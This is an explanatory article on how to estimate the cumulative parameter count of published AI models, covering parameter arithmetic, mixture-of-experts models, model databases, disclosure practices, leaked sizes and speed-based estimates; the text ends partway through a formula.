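# Estimating the Cumulative Parameter Count of Published AI Models

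## What a parameter count is and what a running total adds up

The cumulative parameter count of published AI models is the total number of parameters in all models released up to a given date. Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts and that determine what a model produces from a given input. The running total can be used to describe or forecast the growth of AI. The count is easy to check for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Many leading developers keep the sizes of their models secret, so a total that includes those models rests partly on estimates.

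### Parameters, tokens and training

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, passes numbers through layers of simple units. Most of its parameters are weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit affects a unit in the next layer. Many of the others are biases, constants that a unit adds to its input. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares parameters to adjustable knobs.

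Counting parameters is mostly multiplication. A layer that connects 1,024 units to 4,096 others has 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 4.2 million. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, adds up such products for the original 2017 Transformer, the design from which today's language models descend. The total is about 210 million, close to the 213 million that the model's creators reported. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 700 gigabytes of disk space.

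Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which may split into "un", "believe" and "able". On average, three English words come to about four tokens.

In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A base model is the product of its own pretraining run. Fine-tuning then trains the base model on additional data, for instance to make a chatbot or a coding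 assistant.

Fine-tuning normally changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers its model V4 Pro for download both as a base model and in a fine-tuned version, and lists each at 1.6 trillion parameters. Counting both would give 3.2 trillion parameters from a single pretraining run. The fine-tuned version is a derivative, an altered copy of a base model, and anyone computing a total has to decide whether to include derivatives.

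### Total and active parameters

V4 Pro also shows how one model can have two parameter counts. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, it was the largest open-weight model available when it came out in April 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters to process each token. Each of its 61 layers contains 385 blocks of parameters, called experts. One expert processes every token. A routing step picks 6 of the other 384 for each token, and the rest are not used for that token.

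*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives enough detail to check the headline figures by hand. Each expert in V4 Pro consists of three grids of weights, each 7,168 by 3,072, for a total of about 66 million parameters. With 385 experts in each of 61 layers, the experts contain 1.55 trillion parameters, nearly all of the model's 1.6 trillion. A single token passes through 7 experts in each layer, which amounts to about 28 billion parameters across all layers. The components that every token uses, chiefly the attention mechanism that relates tokens to one another, bring the active parameters to 49 billion, about 3% of the total.

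A dense model, such as GPT-3, has no such routing, so every token uses all the parameters and the two counts are the same. V4 Pro has nine times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer than a third as many on each token.

Which count to use depends on the purpose. Thompson (2026), an independent analyst who keeps a table of more than 800 language models, treats total parameters as a guide to a model's full capacity and active parameters as a guide to what it costs to run. A cumulative total adds up total parameters, so it can rise sharply when developers switch from dense models to mixtures of experts, without a matching rise in computation. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, an early dataset of 139 systems, warned that a mixture-of-experts model can reach a higher count with far less training computation per parameter.

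Published counts also vary slightly depending on what they include. NVIDIA (2026) lists the August 2026 version of V4 Pro, which has an extra module to speed up text generation, at 1.65 trillion parameters. The 3% difference hardly matters in a total that relies on guesses for the sizes of some of the biggest models.

### Stock, yearly addition and doubling time

Let $N_i$ be the total parameters of model $i$ and $t_i$ its release date. The cumulative total at date $t$ is

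$$S(t)=\sum_{i:\,t_i\le t}N_i$$

or, in words, the sum of the total parameters of all counted models released up to that date. It is a stock, like the reading on an odometer. The distance driven in one year corresponds to the yearly addition, which is $S$ at the end of the year minus $S$ at the end of the year before. If developers released $n$ models in year $y$, with a mean size of $\bar N$, then

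$$S(y)-S(y-1)=n_y\,\bar N_y$$

This holds exactly because a mean is a sum divided by a count. It is useful because yearly additions can grow for two reasons: developers may release more models, or the average model may get bigger. If twice as many models come out and their mean size triples, the addition is six times as large. Someone who sees only the sixfold rise cannot tell how much of it came from size.

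A running total can never fall, because no model has a negative size and a model stays in the sum after its developer withdraws it. The total keeps rising even when yearly additions are flat. If developers add 10 trillion parameters every year, the total goes from 10 trillion to 20, 30 and 40 trillion, although the pace of building has not changed. A rising total is therefore no evidence that AI development is speeding up. To see whether it is, one has to look at the yearly additions.

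The usual way to state the speed of growth is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For a total that rises from $S(t_1)$ to $S(t_2)$ it is

$$T=(t_2-t_1)\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln\big(S(t_2)/S(t_1)\big)}$$

A total that quadruples in two years has a doubling time of one year. The same formula works for the number of models, as opposed to their size. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, on 1 October 2022 and 145,306 on 4 March 2023. Those dates are 22 weeks apart, so the formula gives a doubling time of 23 weeks. The study's own figure was 22 weeks, based on a weekly growth rate of 3.16%.

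Researchers often express growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Dividing 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, by that rate gives the doubling time in years. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, estimated that notable models grew by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year from 2018 to 2022, doubling in size roughly every four months. Before 2018, doubling took more than three years. But the data from 2018 to 2022 scattered widely around the trend, and the researchers thought two groups might describe the period better. Models below 20 billion parameters doubled in size about every eight months, while those above 70 billion showed no trend. These doubling times are for the size of individual models and don't apply to a cumulative total, which also depends on the number of releases.

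A doubling time is only useful for forecasting if the growth rate holds. With flat additions of 10 trillion parameters a year, the total doubles from 10 to 20 trillion in one year, but takes two more years to reach 40 trillion and another four to reach 80 trillion. An early measurement would make growth look explosive only because the total started low. If yearly additions themselves double every year, the total soon doubles every year too, and the latest year's models always account for more than half of it. For example, additions of 1, 2, 4 and 8 make 15, of which 8 comes from the latest year.

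### The sum, the largest model and the median

The cumulative total is easy to confuse with the size of the largest model to date or with the median size, which is the middle value when all models are ranked by size. For example, if five models have 1, 1, 1, 10 and 1,000 billion parameters, the median is 1 billion and the sum is 1,013 billion, about 99% of which comes from the largest model. The mean is about 203 billion, which is not close to the size of any of the five.

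The measures come apart further when the set changes:

| Models counted (sizes in billions of parameters) | Largest | Median | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 10 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,013 |
| The five models plus 100 more of size 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,113 |
| The five models plus another of size 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 2,013 |
| The five models, with the largest at 2,000 instead of 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,013 |

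When one giant model accounts for nearly all of the sum, adding a hundred small models might raise it by only a tenth. Adding a second giant of the same size doubles the sum without setting a size record, and overestimating the first giant's size by a factor of two has the same effect. Estimating a cumulative total therefore mostly requires finding the sizes of a few very large models. A dataset can omit thousands of small models with little effect on the sum, although its median would be badly off.

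Real collections of models are lopsided in the same way as the toy example. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the mean size of models downloaded from Hugging Face rose by a factor of 25, from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose from 326 million to 406 million. These figures describe what people download, not what developers release. V4 Pro alone adds as much to a cumulative total as about 3,900 models of the 2025 median size.

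The largest models are the least likely to have a published size. An undisclosed model is one whose developer has not stated its parameter count. Thompson writes that leading developers generally became secretive around 2023. Imputation means filling in a missing value with an estimate. Longpre and colleagues did this on a large scale by inferring parameter counts from model file sizes, which raised the share of models with a usable figure from 23.6% to 98%. This method requires access to the model's files, which developers of undisclosed models seldom provide.

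Coverage is the share of the relevant models that a dataset includes. Incomplete coverage is a separate problem from missing sizes, because a dataset can include a model without listing its parameter count. More than a third of the 3,731 entries in Epoch AI's database have no parameter count.

### Why forecasters look at size

Forecasters began to collect parameter counts for practical reasons. When Epoch AI published its early dataset, research had linked a model's size to its performance, and readers could usually work out the parameter count from a paper that did not state it. Researchers had also found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes). Size, data and compute tend to grow together, so for a time size was a passable stand-in for all three.

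A model's size contributes to its capability but does not measure it. Bengio and colleagues note that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use. Better pretraining also makes a large difference. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek reports that the base model of V4 Flash, with 284 billion total parameters, scored higher on 17 of 24 tests than the base model of its older V3.2, with 671 billion. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimates that the number of parameters the best open models need for a given level of performance halves about every 3.3 months.

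Knowledge of facts may be an exception. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by Bojie Li of Pine AI, examined 100 open-weight models and found that factual recall at a given size had improved almost not at all over time, by about a tenth of what the halving rate would imply. DeepSeek's results fit this only in part. On one test of short factual questions, the base model of V4 Pro scored 55 and that of the smaller V4 Flash scored 30, as their sizes would suggest, but V3.2 scored 28 despite having more than twice as many parameters as V4 Flash.

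## The databases that record model sizes

Computing a running total requires a list of models with their sizes and release dates. The main catalogues are Epoch AI's database, Alan Thompson's Models Table and the Hugging Face Hub. The smallest has about 800 entries and the largest nearly 3 million, mostly because their inclusion rules differ.

### Epoch AI's database

In late November 2026 the database held 3,731 models, the earliest from the 1950s. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the data fields, 2,377 of them (64%) had a parameter count and 1,429 (38%) had a figure for training compute. Adding up the parameter column therefore counts the 1,354 models without a parameter count as zero.

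Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets a low bar for entry: there must be reliable documentation that the model exists, and the model must have a component that learns and must actually have been trained. It doesn't have to be released. Some entries are marked "Unreleased", meaning the public has no access to the model, and a total for released models has to exclude them. The accessibility field is blank for 23% of entries.

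About 30% of the entries, 1,128 models, also count as notable, and studies of trends often use only these. A model can qualify in several ways:

- it improved on the state of the art;
- it has more than 5,000 citations;
- it has more than a million monthly users;
- it was historically important;
- it was expensive to train.

The cost threshold is $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If the most expensive model had cost $500 million, for example, the threshold would be $5 million. Epoch staff can also add models at their discretion. The definitions vary between pages. Epoch AI's FAQ still gives the citation threshold as 1,000, and it defines frontier models as the top ten by training compute at release, while *Records* uses the top five. A trend for "notable" or "frontier" models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing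 which definition was used.

Developers often release a model in several sizes. The database favours the version trained with the most compute and includes others only if they are notable in their own right. For example, Meta's Llama 2 ranges from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the guide's sample record is for the 70-billion version. This rule suits a cumulative total fairly well because the version with the most compute is usually also the largest. The database still includes some derivatives, as 709 entries list a base model that the developer fine-tuned.

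Epoch staff find models through literature reviews, conference papers, news coverage, announcements from AI companies and existing datasets. Epoch also runs an automated web search for new releases every week. The most prominent models usually appear within days, but others can take months, so any total based on this data is incomplete for recent months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, thinner for fields such as audio, and sparse for anything before 2010.

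The number of entries also depends on where Epoch staff have looked. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains that the full set includes models found during separate research projects, such as work on AI for biology. The database grew by 186 models between mid-June and late November 2026, but this growth is a poor measure of how many models developers released in those months.

When staff know only the month of a release, they enter the 15th, and when they know only the year, they enter 1 July. This doesn't affect yearly additions, but it can create a false jump in July on a monthly chart.

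### Counting parameters layer by layer

Most parameter counts come from the developer. If the developer describes a model's design but not its size, Epoch AI counts the parameters in each layer and adds them up. The guide's worked example is the larger version of the 2017 Transformer, a translation model.

The Transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of 1,024 numbers. These vectors are the rows of an embedding table, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. With the guide's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a table has 30,000 × 1,024 entries, or about 31 million. The guide counts two such tables, one for input text and one for output text, plus a final layer of the same size that turns a vector into a score for every possible next token.

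Between the embeddings and the final layer are six pairs of layers. Each pair contains two fully connected blocks, which expand a vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and shrink it again. That takes 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or 8.4 million per block. Each pair also contains three attention blocks, whose size follows from the formula

$$H\,\big(W(2D+N)+NM\big)$$

Here $H$ is the number of attention heads, which work in parallel, and $W$ is the length of the vector that enters each head. $D$ and $N$ are the lengths of the vectors that a head computes from it, and $M$ is the length of the block's output. The guide uses 16 heads, sets $W$, $D$ and $N$ to 64 and sets $M$ to 1,024, which gives 1.2 million parameters per block. The guide's total for all the parts is about 210 million parameters.

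The close match with the reported 213 million is partly luck. Every head in the Transformer receives the full vector of 1,024 numbers, so $W$ should be 1,024, and an attention block really has 4.2 million parameters. In the other direction, the guide counts the two embedding tables and the final layer separately, although the Transformer uses a single shared grid of weights for all three. The real vocabulary was also larger, at about 37,000 tokens. The errors nearly cancel:

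| Part of the model | The guide's method | The actual design |
|---|---|---|
| 18 attention blocks | 22 million | 75 million |
| 12 fully connected blocks | 101 million | 101 million |
| Embeddings and final layer | 92 million | 38 million |
| Total | 215 million (about 210 million with the guide's rounding) | 214 million |

Correcting only the attention blocks would give 268 million, which is 26% too high. When the model's code is public, loading the model and having the computer count its parameters is safer and, according to the guide, can also be simpler. Both methods require a published design, which developers of undisclosed models rarely provide.

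### What the confidence grades cover

Each graded entry in the database is "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have stood for 90% confidence intervals, which means that the true value should fall inside the range nine times in ten. The ranges extend by a factor of about 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. For a recorded value of 1 trillion parameters they would be:

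| Grade | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 330 billion | 3 trillion |
| Likely | 100 billion | 10 trillion |
| Speculative | 32 billion | 31 trillion |

But each entry has only one grade for training compute, parameters and training dataset size. The grade describes the most uncertain of the recorded values, typically compute. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters but no details of its training, and Epoch staff make a rough guess at the compute. The entry would be graded Speculative. Applying that grade to the parameter count would give a range from about 2 billion to 2 trillion, even though the count is known exactly.

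If staff apply the rule correctly, a parameter count is at least as certain as its grade implies, and it can be far more certain. Even the "Confident" grade understates the certainty of many counts, because it includes figures that the developer reported directly. A simulation that used the grades as error margins for parameter counts would therefore overstate the uncertainty in the total.

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains the grades more fully. For instance, an estimate based on a detailed leak might be graded Likely, while one based on models with similar capabilities would be Speculative. Its charts use Epoch AI's data, most recently from a copy made on 26 November 2026, so their agreement with Epoch AI's own charts is no extra evidence that the numbers are right.

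### The Models Table

Thompson (2026) compiles the *Models Table* by hand and updates it on the day a model launches. Most entries are language models, but some are other kinds, such as the protein model ESM3. The parameter column shows total parameters, including for mixture-of-experts models. Almost every model has a figure, because Thompson estimates the sizes that developers keep secret.

His estimates are in italics, and figures from the developer, a paper or another public record are in regular type. If someone copies the table as plain text, the italics are lost, and readers can't tell that the 3 trillion parameters listed for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an estimate while the 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a published figure.

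Thompson bases his estimates on a model's price and test scores, the chips available to its developer, comparisons with open-weight models, news reports and rumours. He also uses private information from several AI companies, which outsiders cannot check. He says an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion on a more cautious reading. That range is much narrower than the one for a Speculative entry in Epoch AI's database, and probably too narrow for some models. The table listed OpenAI's GPT-5 at 300 billion parameters in December 2025 but at 3 trillion by June 2026, so at least one of those figures was wrong by a factor of three or more.

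The table also counts successive versions of a model separately. It lists DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, and ten later models built on it at 685 billion parameters each. (DeepSeek's own figure of 671 billion leaves out an extra prediction module.) Three of the ten come from other organisations, including Microsoft and Perplexity. Together the 11 entries contribute 7.5 trillion parameters, although the later models all inherit most of their training from the first. The table has no column for marking derivatives, so counting only base models means checking the entries and their notes.

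### The Hugging Face Hub

Anyone can upload a model to the Hub, where each model has its own repository, a folder that holds its files and description. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2,942,466 public models there in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, of which 1,145,805 dated from 2025. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the models on the Hub have had fewer than 200 downloads in total.

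Researchers who want a meaningful sample have to discard most of the Hub. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 1,935,844 repositories that were at least about six months old. They dropped those smaller than 300 mebibytes (about 315 megabytes), partly because repositories without model files tend to be small. This left 967,002, of which only 66,909 had two or more likes. The size filter would barely affect a cumulative total, since a repository just below the limit holds only about 157 million parameters at the usual two bytes each. Filtering by likes is riskier because it could exclude large models that few people have liked.

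The Hub's great advantage is that a model's size can often be calculated from its files. Many developers store weights in a format called safetensors, in which each file begins with a header that lists the dimensions of every grid of numbers in the file. As Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains, a program can read the first eight bytes to get the header's length, download only the header, multiply together the dimensions of each grid and add up the results. For BLOOM, an open-weight language model, this method gives 176,247,271,424 parameters and avoids downloading hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

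Even these exact-looking numbers can be wrong. The same page lists 137,022,720 parameters for the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but the model has 124,439,808. Each of the model's 12 layers has a fixed grid of 1,024 × 1,024 values that prevents the layer from looking ahead in the text, and the file stores these grids with the weights. The grids account for the exact difference between the two counts. Training never changes them, so they are not parameters, and counting them makes the model look 10% larger than it is.

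Many repositories have no safetensors header to read. Longpre and colleagues found a usable size field for less than a quarter of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, found that only 6.6% of those with weights used safetensors. This figure may be lower because the study includes a larger share of obscure models.

Longpre and colleagues filled most of the gaps by estimating parameter counts from file sizes, using a formula that explained 86% of the variation in a validation test. That is accurate enough for averages, but estimates for individual models can be far off, especially for compressed copies. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a file to a quarter of its size without removing any parameters, so a formula that assumed 16 bits would give only a quarter of the true count.

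Checking sizes by hand is feasible for the most popular models. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) took sizes from safetensors files and used documentation to fill in missing sizes for the 1,000 most downloaded models, which account for 78% of all downloads from the Hub. However, popularity is a poor guide to size, because more than 92% of the downloads in that analysis were of models with fewer than a billion parameters.

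Base models are also hard to separate from derivatives. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders can name the base model in a metadata field, and the Hub then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, a compressed copy, a merger of several models or an adapter (a small add-on). But uploaders can leave the field blank. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, but more than 200,000 models if it includes everything tagged Qwen.

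Some original models are missing from the Hub. One reply in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Using the HF API for listing models are the following possible*, points out that the official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, has disappeared from the site. A cumulative total should still include such a model, but a new snapshot of the Hub would omit it or include only other people's copies. The Hub also lacks models whose developers never release the weights, such as GPT-5.5, so even a perfect count of its contents would cover only open-weight models.

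| Catalogue | What it counts | What it leaves out | Sizes it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's database | 3,731 models of all types since the 1950s, with a preference for the version that used the most compute | Many smaller versions and little-known models; some recent releases | 2,377, either reported or estimated |
| Our World in Data's charts | Notable models from Epoch AI's database | Models that do not meet the notability criteria | No independent figures |
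| Models Table | More than 800 models, mostly language models, including successive versions | Most image and audio models; nearly all community uploads | Almost all of the 800, including many estimates |
| Hugging Face Hub | Nearly 3 million uploads, including copies and fine-tunes | Models without public weights; deleted models | 23.6% from a size field and 98% with estimates, in the study by Longpre and colleagues |

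## Disclosures, leaks and executives' statements

The model sizes in these catalogues come from sources that vary widely in quality. Anyone can download some of the models and measure them. For others, the source is a remark at an investor conference or a number that nobody can trace.

### How leading developers stopped publishing sizes

OpenAI stated in the paper introducing GPT-3 that the model has 175 billion parameters. Google did the same in 2022 for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion. Both companies published these counts without letting the public download the weights.

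That changed in March 2023 with GPT-4, the first model OpenAI released without disclosing its parameter count, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Around the same time, according to Thompson, Google's DeepMind stopped publishing detailed papers on how it trained its models. Most leading closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) have had no official parameter count since.

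Shortly after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the old race for higher processor clock speeds, which had turned out to be a dead end. That might explain why a company would stop advertising a model's size, but competition is a likelier reason for keeping it secret, since a rival who knows the size can better estimate what the model costs to train and run.

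OpenAI still publishes exact counts when it releases weights. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and broke down their parameters by component. The larger model has 114.71 billion parameters in its fully connected layers, 0.96 billion in its attention layers and 1.16 billion in the parts that turn tokens into vectors and back. The total is 116.83 billion, so the "120b" in the name is almost 3% too high. OpenAI gave no parameter count for o3, its flagship closed model from earlier that year.

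### How many developers state a size

The best recent count by developer comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model per company as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information and had an AI agent search for anything they had missed. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 items, agreed on 89%, and settled the rest by discussion.

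To earn the point for the "basic model properties" indicator, a company must disclose its model's input types, output types, size, components and architecture. The size need only be given to one significant figure, such as "500 billion".

The published scores imply that six companies passed the indicator for basic properties. It is one of four indicators on model information, across which the companies earned 20 points. Five companies earned the point for a detailed description of the architecture, seven for naming any models that theirs derives from, and two for reporting the time and computation needed to run the model. Those 14 points leave six for basic properties.

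All five companies whose flagship models have open weights passed: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. Of the eight closed developers, only Writer, which sells its model to businesses, passed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI failed.

A company that fails may still have disclosed its model's size, because it would also lose the point for not describing the architecture. OpenAI, however, disclosed neither the size nor the architecture of o3, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

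The 13 companies are not a random sample. The researchers contacted 23, and the share that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score also fell, from 58 to 41 out of 100, but only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, so the drop is weak evidence of growing secrecy about size.

A pass rate of 6 in 13 also understates the problem for a cumulative total, because it weights every company equally. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about training compute for the models that, by Epoch AI's estimates, used the most. If the same is true of parameters, most of the undisclosed counts are large.

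Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, also concludes that the most capable models are now the least transparent. It lists parameter counts among the details no longer available for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Fudan University's summary of the report, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (84%) without training code. This figure is not the share of models with unknown sizes, because a developer can publish a model's weights, which reveal its exact size, without publishing its training code.

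### How much weight a statement deserves

The kinds of statement below run from the strongest evidence to the weakest:

| Kind of statement | Example | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | gpt-oss-120b, 116.83 billion | Yes, by counting the parameters in the files |
| Technical report | PaLM, 540 billion | Partly, if the report gives the dimensions of the layers |
| Executive's remark | Grok 3, 3 trillion | No, but the speaker is in a position to know |
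| Press leak | GPT-4, 1.8 trillion | No, and the developer has not confirmed it |
| Rumour or untraced figure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 175 billion | No, and there is no source to assess |

A technical report ranks above an executive's remark because the company publishes it as a formal record, usually with enough detail for readers to spot a mistake. That detail made the hand calculation for DeepSeek's V4 Pro possible. Executives tend to give round numbers, often without specifying total or active parameters, and they may be trying to impress investors. The ranking isn't strict, though, because a detailed leak about a finished model can be better evidence than an executive's remark about one the company hasn't finished training.

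The best-known leak concerns GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3. Thompson associates the figure with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. One rough check is Bojie Li's method, which infers a model's size from how many facts it can recall. It puts GPT-4 at about 670 billion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 223 billion to 2 trillion. The leaked figure is near the top of that range. Thompson argues that the method measures stored knowledge and not the raw parameter count, so its lower estimate is only weak evidence against the leak.

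Using 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is therefore reasonable if the figure is marked as an estimate. If the true size were half that, the cumulative total would fall by 900 billion, or about five times the size of GPT-3.

The sizes in a medical paper that Microsoft researchers posted in December 2024 are weaker evidence. In a Bluesky thread, Kellogg drew attention to its list of popular closed models:

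| Model | Size in the Microsoft paper |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 1.76 trillion |
| o1-preview | about 300 billion |
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion |
| ChatGPT | about 175 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 175 billion |
| o1-mini | about 100 billion |
| GPT-4o mini | about 8 billion |

In a note under the list, the researchers explained that the sizes were estimates from public articles, had no official confirmation, and were included only for context. Kellogg took the list for an accidental leak by people who thought the numbers were public. Microsoft's major investment in OpenAI made this plausible, but the researchers had no obvious inside knowledge of Claude, which Anthropic makes.

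This matters when someone looks for agreement between sources. The list puts GPT-4o at 200 billion parameters, the same as Epoch AI's estimate from the model's speed and price. If the Microsoft researchers took their number from coverage of that estimate, the match is not independent confirmation. The two sources disagree on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimated at 400 billion. The list's GPT-4 figure rounds to the leaked 1.8 trillion and may be the same claim. It also makes up 65% of the list's combined 2.7 trillion parameters, so adding the whole list to a total that already includes the leak would mostly count GPT-4 a second time.

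### xAI's figures for Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, failed the index's indicator for basic properties, but Musk has since given sizes for several of its models. The company had disclosed no parameter count for Grok 3 when it launched the model in February 2025, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*. Nine months later, at an investment conference held by Baron Capital, Musk said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 "are based on a 3 trillion parameter model". The planned Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, which IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported as double the size of its predecessors.

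On 28 June 2026, Musk wrote that Grok 4.5 was in private testing and used "our 1.5T V9 foundation model". Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* described V9 as roughly three times larger than the model then in use. That would give the earlier model about 0.5 trillion parameters, which seems to contradict the 3 trillion Musk had stated in November.

The two statements refer to different earlier models. The comparison in June was with v8-small, a 0.5-trillion-parameter model that was answering users' questions on X, Musk's social network. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) gives the same sizes for both models and calls the new one V9-Medium. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported Musk's explanation that the version released as Grok 4.2 ran on the V8 model with about 0.5 trillion parameters.

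| Version | Size, according to Musk | When he gave it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | November 2025 | Released in February and July 2025 |
| Grok 4.2 (V8) | About 0.5 trillion | May or June 2026 | In public use by mid-2026 |
| Grok 4.5 (V9) | 1.5 trillion | June 2026 | Released in July 2026 |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion, later possibly 10 trillion | November 2025 and April 2026 | Unreleased in early December 2026 |

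Musk's statements can therefore all be true if xAI moved from a base model of 3 trillion parameters to one of 0.5 trillion and then to one of 1.5 trillion. Grok 4.5 would then be half the size of Grok 4. Such a drop would not be unusual. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which The Decoder reported, is a ninth of the size reported for GPT-4.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because they all come from Musk and none of the quoted remarks distinguishes total from active parameters, though total is the natural reading. The match between Grok 4.2 and V8 is the least certain part because it depends on Coinlive's report.

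Grok 4 was a further-trained version of Grok 3's base model, according to xAI statements that Thompson cites. The released versions in the table add 5 trillion parameters (3 + 0.5 + 1.5) to a cumulative total if each base model is counted once, or 8 trillion if Grok 3 and Grok 4 are counted separately.

Grok 5 should not be in the total yet. Thompson lists it at 6 trillion parameters with no release date, so adding up his figures without checking the dates would more than double xAI's total from 5 trillion. Its planned size is also uncertain. In April 2026, Musk said that xAI was training seven models at its Colossus II data centre, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not specify which would become Grok 5, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). xAI originally planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter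 of 2026. In November, Musk suggested it might take another two or three months.

It is unclear whether the versions after Grok 4.5 have new base models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Grok 4.6 followed in August. Musk had promised new models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, which would mean a new base model each time. But Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that he expected Grok 4.7 to improve through additional training on SpaceX data, which sounds more like a derivative. These versions add nothing to a total of base models if they all use V9, but about 1.5 trillion parameters each if they have their own base models of a similar size.

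### What EU rules require

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators learn model sizes that developers keep from the public. Its rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025, require developers to keep technical documentation that includes the number of parameters (Annex XI). The AI Office, which enforces these rules, can request that documentation, but the Act does not require the developer or the AI Office to publish the number.

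Developers have to publish a summary of their training data. Maynard compared 11 of these summaries, including xAI's first, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. For text, a developer only has to choose one of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Six of the 11 models are in the top band, including Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from Hugging Face. SmolLM3-3B has 3 billion parameters and Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion by Musk's account, a 500-fold difference within one band, so the band doesn't help in estimating an undisclosed parameter count.

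A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act, goes slightly further by encouraging them to consider making some of their documentation public. Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed the full code by late 2025, and five of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) had failed the indicator that covers model size. The code came out while Wan and colleagues were still working on the index, and they believe it had no effect on the scores. They expect the Act to improve public information mainly about training data.

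## Estimating size from speed and price

Even when a developer keeps a model's size secret, customers can see how fast it generates text and what it costs. Both depend on size, because the chips running the model must repeatedly read its parameters from memory.

### The memory-bandwidth bound

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token normally takes another pass through the model. On every pass the chips fetch parameters from memory. The rate at which they can do this is their memory bandwidth. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from NVIDIA's research arm, list bandwidth among the basic limits on speed, together with memory capacity and the time chips spend synchronising. For a single user, bandwidth sets a ceiling:

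$$\text{tokens per second}\le\frac{W}{p\,N_{\text{active}}}$$

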